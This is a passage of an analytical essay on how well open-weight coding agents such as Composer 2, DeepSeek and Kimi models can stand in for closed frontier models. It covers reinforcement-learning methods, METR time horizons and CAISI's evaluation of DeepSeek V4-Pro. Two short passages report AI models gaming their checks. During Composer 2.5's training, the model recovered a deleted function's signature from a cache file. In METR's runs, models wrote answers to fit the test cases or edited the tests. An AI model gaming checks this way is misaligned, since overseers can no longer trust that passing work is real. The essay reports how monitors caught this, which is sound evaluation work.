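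The second stage was reinforcement learning. Cursor ran the model in a close copy of its own harness, with the same tools that customers' agents use, and had it attempt each task several times. Each attempt earned a reward, and training made attempts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If the rewards are *r*₁ to *r*ₙ and their average is *r̄*, attempt *i* counts in proportion to *r*ᵢ − *r̄*. Some versions also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. Cursor didn't, because when every attempt solves the task, the rewards hardly differ, and dividing by a tiny number turns trivial differences in behaviour into large updates.

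Long tasks can overflow the model's context, so Cursor trained the model to summarize its work and continue from the summary. Each summary received the same reward as the final result. Summaries that left out something important led to worse code and therefore a lower reward, so the model learned to write better ones.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* compares the resulting model with its base and several other models. Figures in brackets are scores reported by the models' makers.

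| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (the base) | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| GLM-5 (open-weight) | 42.7 | 66.9 (73.3) | 59.6 (56.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

On CursorBench, the further training raised K2.5's score by 25 points, past Opus 4.6 and most of the way to GPT-5.4. CursorBench is in some ways a better test than the public ones. Its tasks are private, and the median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, against 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual. Its instructions are also much shorter and vaguer, as real requests tend to be. But the tasks come from Cursor's own engineers, and Cursor trained Composer 2 to do this kind of work in the same harness it used for the test, so one would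 expect the model to do unusually well.

The gains on public tests are smaller. Moonshot reported a score of 73.0 for K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, so Composer 2's 73.7 is hardly an improvement. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2 gained 14 points over K2.5 in Cursor's harness. GLM-5, which Cursor had not trained, came within about two points of Composer 2 on that test but trailed it by almost 19 on CursorBench. Much of the improvement seems to be in the kind of work Cursor's own customers and engineers do. That would suit a lab that mainly wants an agent for its own codebase, but it makes the CursorBench result a poor guide to performance on other work.

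In May, Cursor got better results from the same K2.5 checkpoint with Composer 2.5, which it trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks, according to *Introducing Composer 2.5*. For some of these tasks, an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase, and the model has to rebuild it so that the existing tests pass. The model found ways to cheat, such as recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. Cursor needed monitoring tools to catch this.

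Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on a newer version of CursorBench, against 64.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. *Model Drop*, by handyai, reports that it nearly matched Opus 4.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 69.3% to 69.4%, but trailed GPT-5.5, which scored 82.7%. Artificial Analysis, which has no stake in Cursor, ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents (*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*).

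Cursor's work on the base model took a lot of compute. The company told The Decoder and other outlets that additional training and reinforcement learning had used 85% of the compute budget. If the other 15% is what Moonshot spent on the base, Cursor used more than five times as much compute as Moonshot. The further training also needed software that could run hundreds of thousands of isolated coding environments at once. Large AI labs have most of the staff and equipment for such work, unlike small research groups.

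Claude and OpenAI's models remained available in Cursor's editor while the company built Composer, and its engineers could presumably use them to write the training code. A lab cut off from those models, with only open-weight agents to use, would probably have taken longer to build a similar model.

### OpenAI's eleven weeks' notice

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would end its contract to supply Cursor with models and proposed a shutoff date of 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the company could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, because Twitter had broken a contract under Musk and xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. The contract gave OpenAI a limited period to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI chose the longest notice the contract allowed,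 but would not supply future models, including its forthcoming Astra.

The research firm IDC considered distillation a real risk because an editor produces a large, organised stream of a model's outputs, and the same company now owned both Cursor and Grok. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) noted that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misuse. The planned cut was much milder than the one Windsurf had faced, because Cursor's customers could have kept using OpenAI's existing models by paying OpenAI directly and entering their own access keys.

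OpenAI's cutoff of Cursor never took effect. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived. On 2 December, it announced a new agreement that kept its models in the editor and added Astra, with stronger protections on the use of their outputs (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). SpaceX had renamed Cursor as Grok Build that same week. The dispute delayed Cursor's access to OpenAI's newest models, but the older ones stayed available throughout.

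Anthropic, by contrast, increased its support for Cursor. Hours after OpenAI's August notice, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown promised more computing capacity for Claude inside Cursor, according to The State of AI. Anthropic had barred xAI's engineers in January but was now supporting a product that belonged to xAI's owner, SpaceX. IDC suggested that Anthropic wanted to protect its access to SpaceX's computing power, which is plausible but unconfirmed. If so, a competitor's access can depend on what else the two companies need from each other. There is no public record of whether Anthropic also let xAI's own researchers use Claude again, so the length of the January cut is uncertain.

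### Starting from scratch or from Kimi

xAI responded to its loss by building a closed model of its own, and Cursor prepared for a possible loss by training an open one further. Cursor had a competitive coding model first. Composer 2 was close to the best closed models on Cursor's own test in March, when xAI was abandoning its second coding tool. Starting from Kimi spared Cursor the cost of training a trillion-parameter model from nothing, and it could concentrate on the one kind of work it cared about.

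The comparison is somewhat unfair to xAI, which was trying to build a general model to rival ChatGPT and Claude while losing its founders. Cursor also had years of experience with how programmers use agents. By May, Cursor was working with xAI to train a much larger model from scratch, using ten times as much computing in total. Cursor may have concluded that K2.5 was limiting its progress, or access to a supercomputer may have made training a new base model feasible.

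Cursor's approach is the more realistic one for most refused labs, and it can give them a better fallback than the open-weight models anyone can download. Further training raises *f*, the speed-up from the fallback, and so reduces the share of research speed that the lab loses. But the training takes engineers and GPUs away from other research, and the lab has to repeat it as closed frontier models improve. Cursor updated Composer about two months after releasing it. An estimate of the loss should subtract this effort from the benefit of the improved agent, but neither Cursor nor xAI has published the figures needed to do so.

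## METR's tests of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models, 2024 to 2025

In June 2025 METR published time horizons for six open-weight models, four from DeepSeek and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. METR had already measured closed models, so this is one of the few direct comparisons of open and closed models as agents, and an early one. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the open models of summer 2026 with DeepSeek R1, which it says "no one actually used" for economically valuable work. No lab would choose R1 as its fallback now, but METR's tests show how large the gap between open and closed models was when open-weight agents first became usable, and how hard that gap is to measure.

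### 1,048 runs per model

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on tasks from two existing collections, HCAST and RE-Bench, and on 66 new, shorter tasks. HCAST and the short tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, while RE-Bench consists of a few long problems in machine learning research. The people were new to the project, so METR treats a two-hour task as work that would take two hours for a new hire or freelancer, not for someone who already knows the code.

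For the DeepSeek and Qwen tests, METR ran each model eight times on 131 tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench, or 1,048 runs per model, and used the short tasks as well in estimating the horizon. It then fitted a curve relating success to task length. One way to write the curve is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *p* is the model's chance of success, and *β* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is exactly one half, so *h* is the time horizon.

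METR ran all six models in a harness called Triframe, with small adjustments for each. METR's report on an earlier test, *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results*, explains how Triframe works. At each step the model writes a plan, then proposes three commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it. The model rates each command twice, and Triframe runs the one with the highest average rating.

METR allowed eight million tokens per run for the two R1 models, which reason at length before acting, and two million for the others. It expected a larger budget to make a substantial difference only for Qwen2.5-72B, but that model's host was too unreliable to test this.

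METR used a monitor built on OpenAI's o4-mini to check the transcripts for cheating, and scored the runs it caught as zero. The newer R1 cheated most often, with 15 attempts in 1,048 runs. Cheating agents usually wrote answers to fit the test cases or edited the tests. These attempts were too rare to affect the horizons much.

### From two minutes to half an hour

The table gives METR's estimates in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets. The last column shows the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time.

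| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open-weight** | | | |
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 2.2 (0.7–4.7) | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 5.2 (2.2–10.8) | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 18.5 (8.8–34.7) | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 26.9 (13.7–50.6) | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | March 2025 | 23.1 (11.0–41.8) | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 31.2 (13.0–63.9) | 3.8 |
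| **Closed** | | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 18.2 (9.3–35.0) | 3.2 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22.1 (11.4–40.1) | 4.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | 29.0 (13.0–58.4) | 4.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39.2 (17.8–82.2) | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 54.2 (27.9–89.0) | 15.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 92.2 (46.2–169.4) | 20.4 |

The time horizon of open-weight models grew about fourteenfold in a year. Much of that growth came with DeepSeek-V3, which was released three months after Qwen2.5-72B and had more than three times its horizon. Qwen2.5-72B had only about matched the original GPT-4, which was eighteen months older.

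DeepSeek-V3, released on 26 December 2024, had almost the same time horizon as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 20 June 2024, which gives a backward-looking lag of 6.2 months. R1-0528, released on 28 May 2025, had a lag of 5.7 months, because the first closed model with at least its time horizon was o1, released on 5 December 2024. METR similarly concluded that the DeepSeek models of mid-2025 were about as capable as the frontier models of late 2024.

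These lags are imprecise because a small difference in time horizon can change which closed model is used for comparison. DeepSeek-V3's horizon was fifteen seconds longer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, so if the closed model must have at least matched the open model's score, the comparison moves to o1-preview and the lag falls to 3.5 months. If R1-0528's horizon had been two and a quarter minutes shorter, the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have matched it and R1-0528's lag would have been 7.2 months.

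Estimates for the original R1 vary even more. The June results put it three months behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gets 130 days, or 4.3 months, from an index that combines many benchmarks. METR's earlier test, on an older set of 76 tasks, gave R1 a horizon of 35 minutes and led METR to put the best open-weight models about seven months behind. (R1 did worse on RE-Bench taken alone, where it was only about level with GPT-4o.)

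Comparing horizons directly avoids having to choose a match. A lab that lost o3 in June 2025 and fell back on R1-0528 could have delegated tasks about a third as long at 50% reliability, and less than a fifth as long at 80%. At 80% reliability, R1-0528 was no better than DeepSeek-V3, although the confidence intervals are too wide to be sure. Reliability matters to a lab because an engineer has to find and fix whatever the agent gets wrong.

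### How much the minutes mean

The uncertainty is largest in the range where most of the early open-weight models fall. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 METR tasks and 26 models without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. For tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, length had almost no bearing on difficulty for an AI. Outside that range, the relationship was close to what METR assumes. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 to 30 minutes with a much smaller improvement than it needs to rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

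So the minutes probably overstate the improvement from Qwen2-72B to R1, and small differences among the DeepSeek models and the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet mean little. But the threefold gap in minutes between R1-0528 and o3 should reflect a real difference in ability, because it begins roughly where the flat stretch ends.

The human times are uncertain too. METR mostly uses the average time of people who succeeded, and for some tasks it has only an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Errors of this kind should mostly move open and closed models together, so they affect the comparison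 less than the horizons themselves.

Other problems affect the open-weight models more. METR spent about one working day per model on elicitation, which means adjusting the prompts and harness to improve a model's performance. It had spent longer on some earlier models, and several closed models ran in different harnesses. In the earlier test of R1, METR improved the agent noticeably with less than a week of work. R1 sometimes invented the result of a command it had never run, or got stuck debugging its own code when starting again would have worked better. A lab that depended on R1 would have had months to work around these failures, so METR's figure may be too low for a committed user.

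METR also ran the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to outside hosts. In the earlier R1 test, METR discarded about 3% of runs because the hosts were unstable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that testing an open model requires a host that serves it correctly and keeps no data, because most of METR's tasks are private. A lab running the weights on its own machines would avoid a bad host but could introduce its own bugs.

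### From Kimi K2 to Kimi K2 Thinking

In July 2025, soon after METR's report, Chinese companies released three models aimed at coding agents: Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5. METR's public log of measurements includes none of them. The next open-weight model METR added was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, in August.

WeirdML, a benchmark of 19 unusual machine learning problems that models solve by writing code, fills part of the gap. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and models from the Qwen3 family had roughly caught up with DeepSeek's R1 models by that summer but not passed them. Eleven months after OpenAI introduced its first o1 model, no open-weight model had matched it on this test. METR's results suggest a shorter lag, since R1's horizon was slightly longer than o1-preview's. If WeirdML is a good guide, the July releases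 gave labs more choice of fallback without making the best one much stronger, at least for this kind of work.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. According to Moonshot's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model could make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row. It was also easier to host than the earlier K2 because it was smaller, at about 594 GB compared with just over a terabyte (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

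*Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model scored 42.1% on WeirdML, level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which was then three months old. The model therefore lagged closed models by at least three months on this test, and by longer if another closed model reached that score earlier.

METR added Kimi K2 Thinking and OpenAI's new GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to its chart on 19 November. Based on METR's fitted curves, Kimi would need about two independent tries to match the OpenAI model's success rate on tasks that the OpenAI model solved half the time. It would need more than two to match Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released five days later. Some people have concluded from figures like these that a lab can make up for a weaker agent by running it twice.

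### Trying twice

Open-weight models are cheap, which makes repeated attempts at a task attractive. METR found that the best ones in early 2025 were 5 to 28 times cheaper than closed models of similar ability, depending on the host. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

On METR's curves, two attempts by R1-0528, the cheaper model, seem more likely to succeed than one attempt by o3. On a 92-minute task, o3 has a 50% chance of success and R1-0528 about 33%, which two attempts would raise to 55% (1 − 0.67²). On a 20-minute task, o3 has an 80% chance and R1-0528 about 57%, which two attempts would raise to 81%.

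But the 33% is an average over many tasks. It may include some that R1-0528 nearly always solves and many that it never solves, where a second attempt would not help. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 has a 50% chance of solving each of the mixed tasks, its overall average is also 50%.

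| Attempts | If every task has a 50% chance | With GPT-5's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 4 | 94% | 65% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 67% |

Most of the predicted gain from repeated attempts disappears. Because (1 − *p*)^*n* is a convex function of *p*, putting the average *p* into the formula overestimates the success rate whenever tasks differ in difficulty, and never underestimates it.

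For a weaker model, the share of tasks it can never solve is presumably larger. As an invented example, suppose R1-0528 always solves a sixth of the 92-minute tasks, solves another third half the time, and never solves the rest. It still averages 33% on a single attempt. Two attempts would give 42%, short of o3's 50%, and no number of attempts would take it past 50%. Kimi K2 Thinking's results on individual tasks also suggest that weaker models have a larger share of tasks they can't solve. Beyond a certain task length, it almost always failed, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Opus 4.5 still solved some tasks.

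The lab also has to recognise which attempt worked. METR can do this because it chose tasks that a program can score. If a lab can't tell and picks one of two attempts at random, its success rate stays at 33%. Suppose instead that it has a test that accepts every correct answer and 30% of wrong ones, and it keeps the first answer that passes. Even if the attempts are fully independent, it gets a correct answer about 48% of the time (0.33 + 0.67 × 0.7 × 0.33). In another 30% of cases, it accepts a wrong answer and may build on it.

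Some of an agent's work is easy to check. An engineer can rerun a program that used to crash, or measure whether new code runs faster and gives the same output. An explanation of why a training run became unstable is much harder to check, because the lab may need another expensive run to find out whether the agent was right.

METR's RE-Bench results are less encouraging about repeated attempts than the formula. R1 needed a budget of sixteen hours, split into many half-hour attempts, to do about as well as o1 did with one hour. A lab with access to o1 or o3 can also make repeated attempts. If attempts are independent, a second one raises o3's success rate on the 92-minute tasks from 50% to 75%, so the lab that kept its access stays ahead unless it is limited by money. For a lab that was refused access and uses its own servers, extra attempts also take GPUs away from experiments.

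Repeated attempts are still worth having on tasks of middling difficulty with a good automatic test. They just don't turn R1-0528 into o3.

### Harder tasks in 2026

By 2026, METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models well. In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set with 31 tasks lasting at least eight hours, up from 14. In May, METR still warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

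In November, METR reported results on a wider set of tasks, including much longer and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that abilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Progress remained exponential on tasks with checkable answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

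METR also tested models on work that calls for judgement by asking them to design new AI evaluations. Its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models are improving at this work too. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it. But a model with a long horizon on checkable tasks can't necessarily do an equally long stretch of a researcher's work.

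It is unclear whether METR has measured any open-weight model on these newest tasks. The original chart included Kimi K2 Thinking, but Time Horizon 1.1 launched with no Chinese models, and all the additions in METR's log from February to May 2026 were closed models. DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3 came out after Kimi K2 Thinking and are much stronger candidates for a fallback. Without a METR measurement, a time horizon for either has to be extrapolated from other benchmarks.

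## DeepSeek V4 Pro as rated by its maker, its engineers and the US government

There is no METR time horizon for DeepSeek V4-Pro, so a lab considering the model as a fallback has to rely on other evidence. DeepSeek published benchmark scores, results on a coding test drawn from its own engineers' work, and a survey of its staff. A week after the release, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, published its own evaluation. DeepSeek put the model three to six months behind the best closed models, and CAISI put it about eight months behind. Which estimate to accept depends mostly on which tests one trusts.

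### DeepSeek's scorecard

DeepSeek's technical report compares V4-Pro, at its highest reasoning setting, with closed models from early 2026 and other open-weight models. These are some of the report's scores on agent tests, in percent. A dash means DeepSeek gave no score.

| Test | V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.6 | 80.8 | – | 80.6 | 80.2 |
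| SWE-bench Pro | 55.4 | 57.3 | 57.7 | 54.2 | 58.6 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.2 | 77.5 | – | – | 76.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 67.9 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 68.5 | 66.7 |

V4-Pro is within three points of Opus 4.6 on all four tests, but well behind GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench. DeepSeek considers V4-Pro about as good a coding agent as Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, and says all three trail the closed models. Its estimate of a three-to-six-month lag refers to reasoning, where V4-Pro beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* applies the estimate to the whole model, and finds it broadly consistent with a US lead of about seven months.

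DeepSeek's scorecard leaves out two newer closed models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 a week before V4-Pro, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within a day of it. handyai used published scores to compare them with V4-Pro. Opus 4.7 scored 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro, nine points more than V4-Pro, and GPT-5.5 scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench, fifteen points more. DeepSeek had a week to add Opus 4.7 but could hardly have tested GPT-5.5 in time. A lab cut off in late April would have lost these two models, so they are the right comparison for measuring its loss.

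### Thirty tasks from DeepSeek's engineers

DeepSeek is one of the few labs to have published a test of how well a model does the lab's own work. It collected about 200 difficult tasks from more than 50 of its engineers and kept 30 after filtering for quality. The tasks used PyTorch, CUDA, Rust and C++ and involved building features, fixing bugs, reorganising code and diagnosing faults, so they resemble the engineering that goes into training a model. Each came with the original code, a working environment and a human-written scoring guide.

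V4-Pro passed 67% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 47%, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 70%, or 73% with its thinking mode on, and the best closed model in the comparison passed 80%.

The test had only 30 tasks, so the percentage gaps reflect small differences in the number solved. V4-Pro solved 20 tasks and Opus 4.5 solved 21. DeepSeek writes that V4-Pro "significantly outperforms" Sonnet 4.5, which solved 14, so the claim depends on a difference of six tasks. If V4-Pro solved every task that Sonnet did and six more, a result this lopsided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. More likely, each model solved some tasks that the other missed. If V4-Pro alone solved nine and Sonnet alone solved three, the probability rises to about 15%. The 95% confidence interval for V4-Pro's score is roughly 49% to 81%.

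A bigger worry is that DeepSeek discarded about 170 of the 200 tasks and does not explain its criteria. Removing unclear tasks would be a natural way to raise quality, but it would also have removed some of the work V4-Pro does worst, since DeepSeek's staff complain that the model misreads vague instructions. V4-Pro may also have had an advantage on DeepSeek's own code, as Composer 2 did on Cursor's.

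Still, these results give a lab cut off from closed models better evidence than another public leaderboard would. If they are taken at face value, V4-Pro failed ten of the thirty tasks and the best closed model failed six.

### A survey of people who already used it

DeepSeek also asked 85 of its developers and researchers whether V4-Pro was ready to be their default and main coding model, compared with other frontier models. 52% said yes, 39% leaned towards yes and fewer than 9% said no. Respondents found its results satisfactory on most tasks, but mentioned trivial mistakes, occasional overthinking and trouble with vague prompts.

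The favourable answers add up to 91%, but only about 44 people gave a plain yes. The sample also leaned towards approval, because all the respondents work for the company that makes the model and already used it for agentic coding in their daily work. Colleagues who had tried V4-Pro briefly and gone back to something else might not have qualified.

It is also hard to know what the engineers were comparing V4-Pro with. Anthropic bars Chinese companies from using its models, and DeepSeek says it included the outside models in its coding test strictly for evaluation. If its engineers kept to that, few of them had recent experience of working with Opus 4.6 all day. Their approval of V4-Pro would mean more if they had been using Claude anyway, like the researchers Lambert met at other Chinese labs, but DeepSeek could hardly have disclosed that.

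DeepSeek also did not measure how long tasks took. An engineer could reasonably accept a main tool that makes them 15% slower if the better tool is off limits. The survey is decent evidence that engineers at an AI lab can work with V4-Pro every day, but it gives no value for *f*, the research speed-up from the fallback.

Engineers outside DeepSeek were a little less impressed. KrASIA's *How do industry professionals in China view DeepSeek V4's strengths and limits* collects interviews with developers, founders and investors who had used V4 for about three days. Huang Dongxu, CTO of the database company PingCAP, rated it about level with Claude Sonnet 4.5 or 4.6. It usually succeeded on the first attempt with programs of several thousand to 10,000 lines, but Huang had not yet tried it on large, complex systems. Huang also liked having less reason to worry about Anthropic or OpenAI cutting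 off access, because earlier cutoffs had broken some workflows.

Li Bojie, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, also put V4-Pro at about the level of Sonnet 4.6, but called its hallucinations and unstable tool calls serious weaknesses. Li worried that errors compound over long chains of steps. If an agent needs 300 steps and cannot recover from a mistake, it finishes 74% of its tasks when each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, but only 22% when each step succeeds 99.5% of the time. Real agents recover from many mistakes, and Li recommended a harness that validates each call and retries the failures. But a difference in reliability that users barely notice on short jobs could matter a lot on the long ones that labs most want to delegate.

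### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI (2026) ran V4-Pro on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the results, it borrowed from item response theory, a method that educational testers use to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. Each model *i* has an ability *θᵢ*, each task *j* has a difficulty *δⱼ*, and the model solves the task with probability

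*pᵢⱼ* = σ(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has an even chance of success. The odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), are e^(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels the difficulty and leaves e^(*θ*₁ − *θ*₂). So the formula assumes that the stronger model's odds are higher by the same factor on every task.

CAISI estimated the abilities of 35 models from 16 benchmarks, weighting the five subjects equally. On its scale, every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. CAISI put GPT-5.5 at 1260, Opus 4.6 at 999, V4-Pro at 800 and OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini at 749. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4-Pro means its odds of solving a given task are 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, times as high. Given the margin of error of 28 points on each score, that ratio could be roughly 10 to 16.

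The gap between V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 matters far more on tasks where V4-Pro often fails. On tasks where V4-Pro succeeds 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99% of the time, and an engineer might not notice the difference. If V4-Pro's success rate is 50%, GPT-5.5's should be 93%. If V4-Pro's is 10%, GPT-5.5's should be 58%, which can decide whether the task is worth delegating.

The figure of 12.5 also looks too big beside the benchmark scores. On PortBench, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4-Pro 44%, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were only 4.5 times as high. Much of the discrepancy comes from averaging. On a test with equal numbers of easy, middling and hard tasks, where V4-Pro's chances were 99%, 50% and 1%, it would average 50%. Multiplying its odds by 12.5 on every task would raise that average to just 68%, and so only about double the odds for the test as a whole, because the easy tasks have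 almost no room for improvement and V4-Pro would still fail most of the hard ones.

CAISI converted the gap in points into a backward-looking lag in months by finding when the best US model was as capable as V4-Pro is now. The closest match was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

### PortBench and SWE-bench Verified

PortBench is CAISI's own held-out benchmark, in which a model has to rewrite a command-line tool in a different programming language. The table shows percentage scores on PortBench and CAISI's other tests, with the three mathematics tests averaged.

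| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4-Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 74 | 73 |
| PortBench (held-out) | 78 | 60 | 44 | 41 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, held-out) | 79 | 63 | 46 | – |
| FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 96 | 91 | 90 | 87 |
| Mathematics | 98 | 94 | 96 | 92 |

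V4-Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 7 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 34 on PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini, OpenAI's small closed model, has almost the same pair of scores as V4-Pro. So unless OpenAI tuned GPT-5.4 mini heavily to public tests, the wider gap on PortBench does not show that DeepSeek did so with V4-Pro, deliberately or not.

A simpler explanation is that the flawed problems in SWE-bench Verified leave GPT-5.5 little room to pull ahead, while PortBench leaves plenty. Porting a tool is also a well-specified job, since the original program shows what the new one must do, so a lab would readily give it to an agent. V4-Pro scored 44% on PortBench, about the same as a small, cheap closed model, and this is probably the most discouraging result for a lab that hopes to rely on it.

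### Is CAISI's number too harsh?

Florian Brand made the best case against CAISI's estimate in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter written with Lambert in 2026. They trace the large gap in points to three of the nine tests and find fault with each. CAISI ran V4-Pro on only part of the cybersecurity test and used its statistical model to fill in the rest. PortBench is private, so outsiders can't inspect it. On ARC-AGI-2, CAISI's scoring method differs from the one behind the public leaderboard.

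Brand is right that the comparison depends heavily on the three disputed tests. On the other six, V4-Pro averages 87.8% and Opus 4.6 averages 87.2%, which supports DeepSeek's view that the two are roughly equal. On the disputed three, V4-Pro is 14 to 17 points behind.

The match with GPT-5 seems to depend on them too. Four of the tests also appear in CAISI's earlier report on Kimi K2 Thinking, where GPT-5 scored 63% on SWE-bench Verified, 87% on GPQA Diamond and 92% on each of two mathematics tests. V4-Pro beats it on all four, by 11 points on SWE-bench Verified. CAISI may have changed its settings between the two reports, but the eight-month figure looks like an average over work where V4-Pro is clearly better than GPT-5 and work where it is no better or worse.

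But throwing out the three tests would leave mostly public benchmarks on which every model scores well, and those are the least able to reveal a difference. The specific complaints are also weaker than they first appear. CAISI's scoring on ARC-AGI-2 lowered the closed models' results too. A commenter on *how far behind are open models* gives the official scores as about 69% for Opus 4.6 and 85% for GPT-5.5, while CAISI reported 63% and 79%. Epoch AI found in October that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity, so a substantial lag there is believable even if CAISI's score is unreliable.

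Brand's other objection concerns the harness. CAISI used a basic agent with a fixed budget of tokens, while developers train their models to work in products such as Claude Code. CAISI's own figures give this some support. DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4-Pro on SWE-bench Verified and CAISI measured 74%, a drop of more than six points. Opus 4.6 fell by less than two, from 80.8% to 79%. A tight budget would hurt a model that tends to overthink, and a lab running V4-Pro on its own servers could let it think for longer. Some of the difference could equally come from DeepSeek having used a harness that suited its model. (Lambert, whose name is also on the newsletter, thinks the closed models are further ahead than Brand does.)

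CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and the Trump administration has told it to assess Chinese models. When it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that Artificial Analysis's index shows a steady gap between the US and China, whereas CAISI found a widening one. ollin, a commenter on Hacker News, wrote that a cynic could summarise the report as the US government finding that US models win on tests only it can run. An evaluator could bias such a result without fabricating anything, by looking harder for bugs when a favoured model does badly.

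CAISI committed to its benchmarks before the evaluation, so it did not pick them for their results. It ran V4-Pro on rented GPUs with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond to check for configuration errors. It also published findings favourable to DeepSeek, including near-parity in mathematics and lower costs than a comparable US model.

These precautions make crude bias unlikely, but GPQA Diamond consists of science questions and would not reveal a fault in how the agent calls tools or keeps track of a long task. CAISI promised a fuller description of PortBench. Ideally, someone without a stake in the result would run a similar porting test, giving each model the harness it works best in. Until then, eight months seems a reasonable estimate for demanding agent work and too pessimistic for the tasks that public benchmarks cover.

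### Public and private tests across 17 benchmarks

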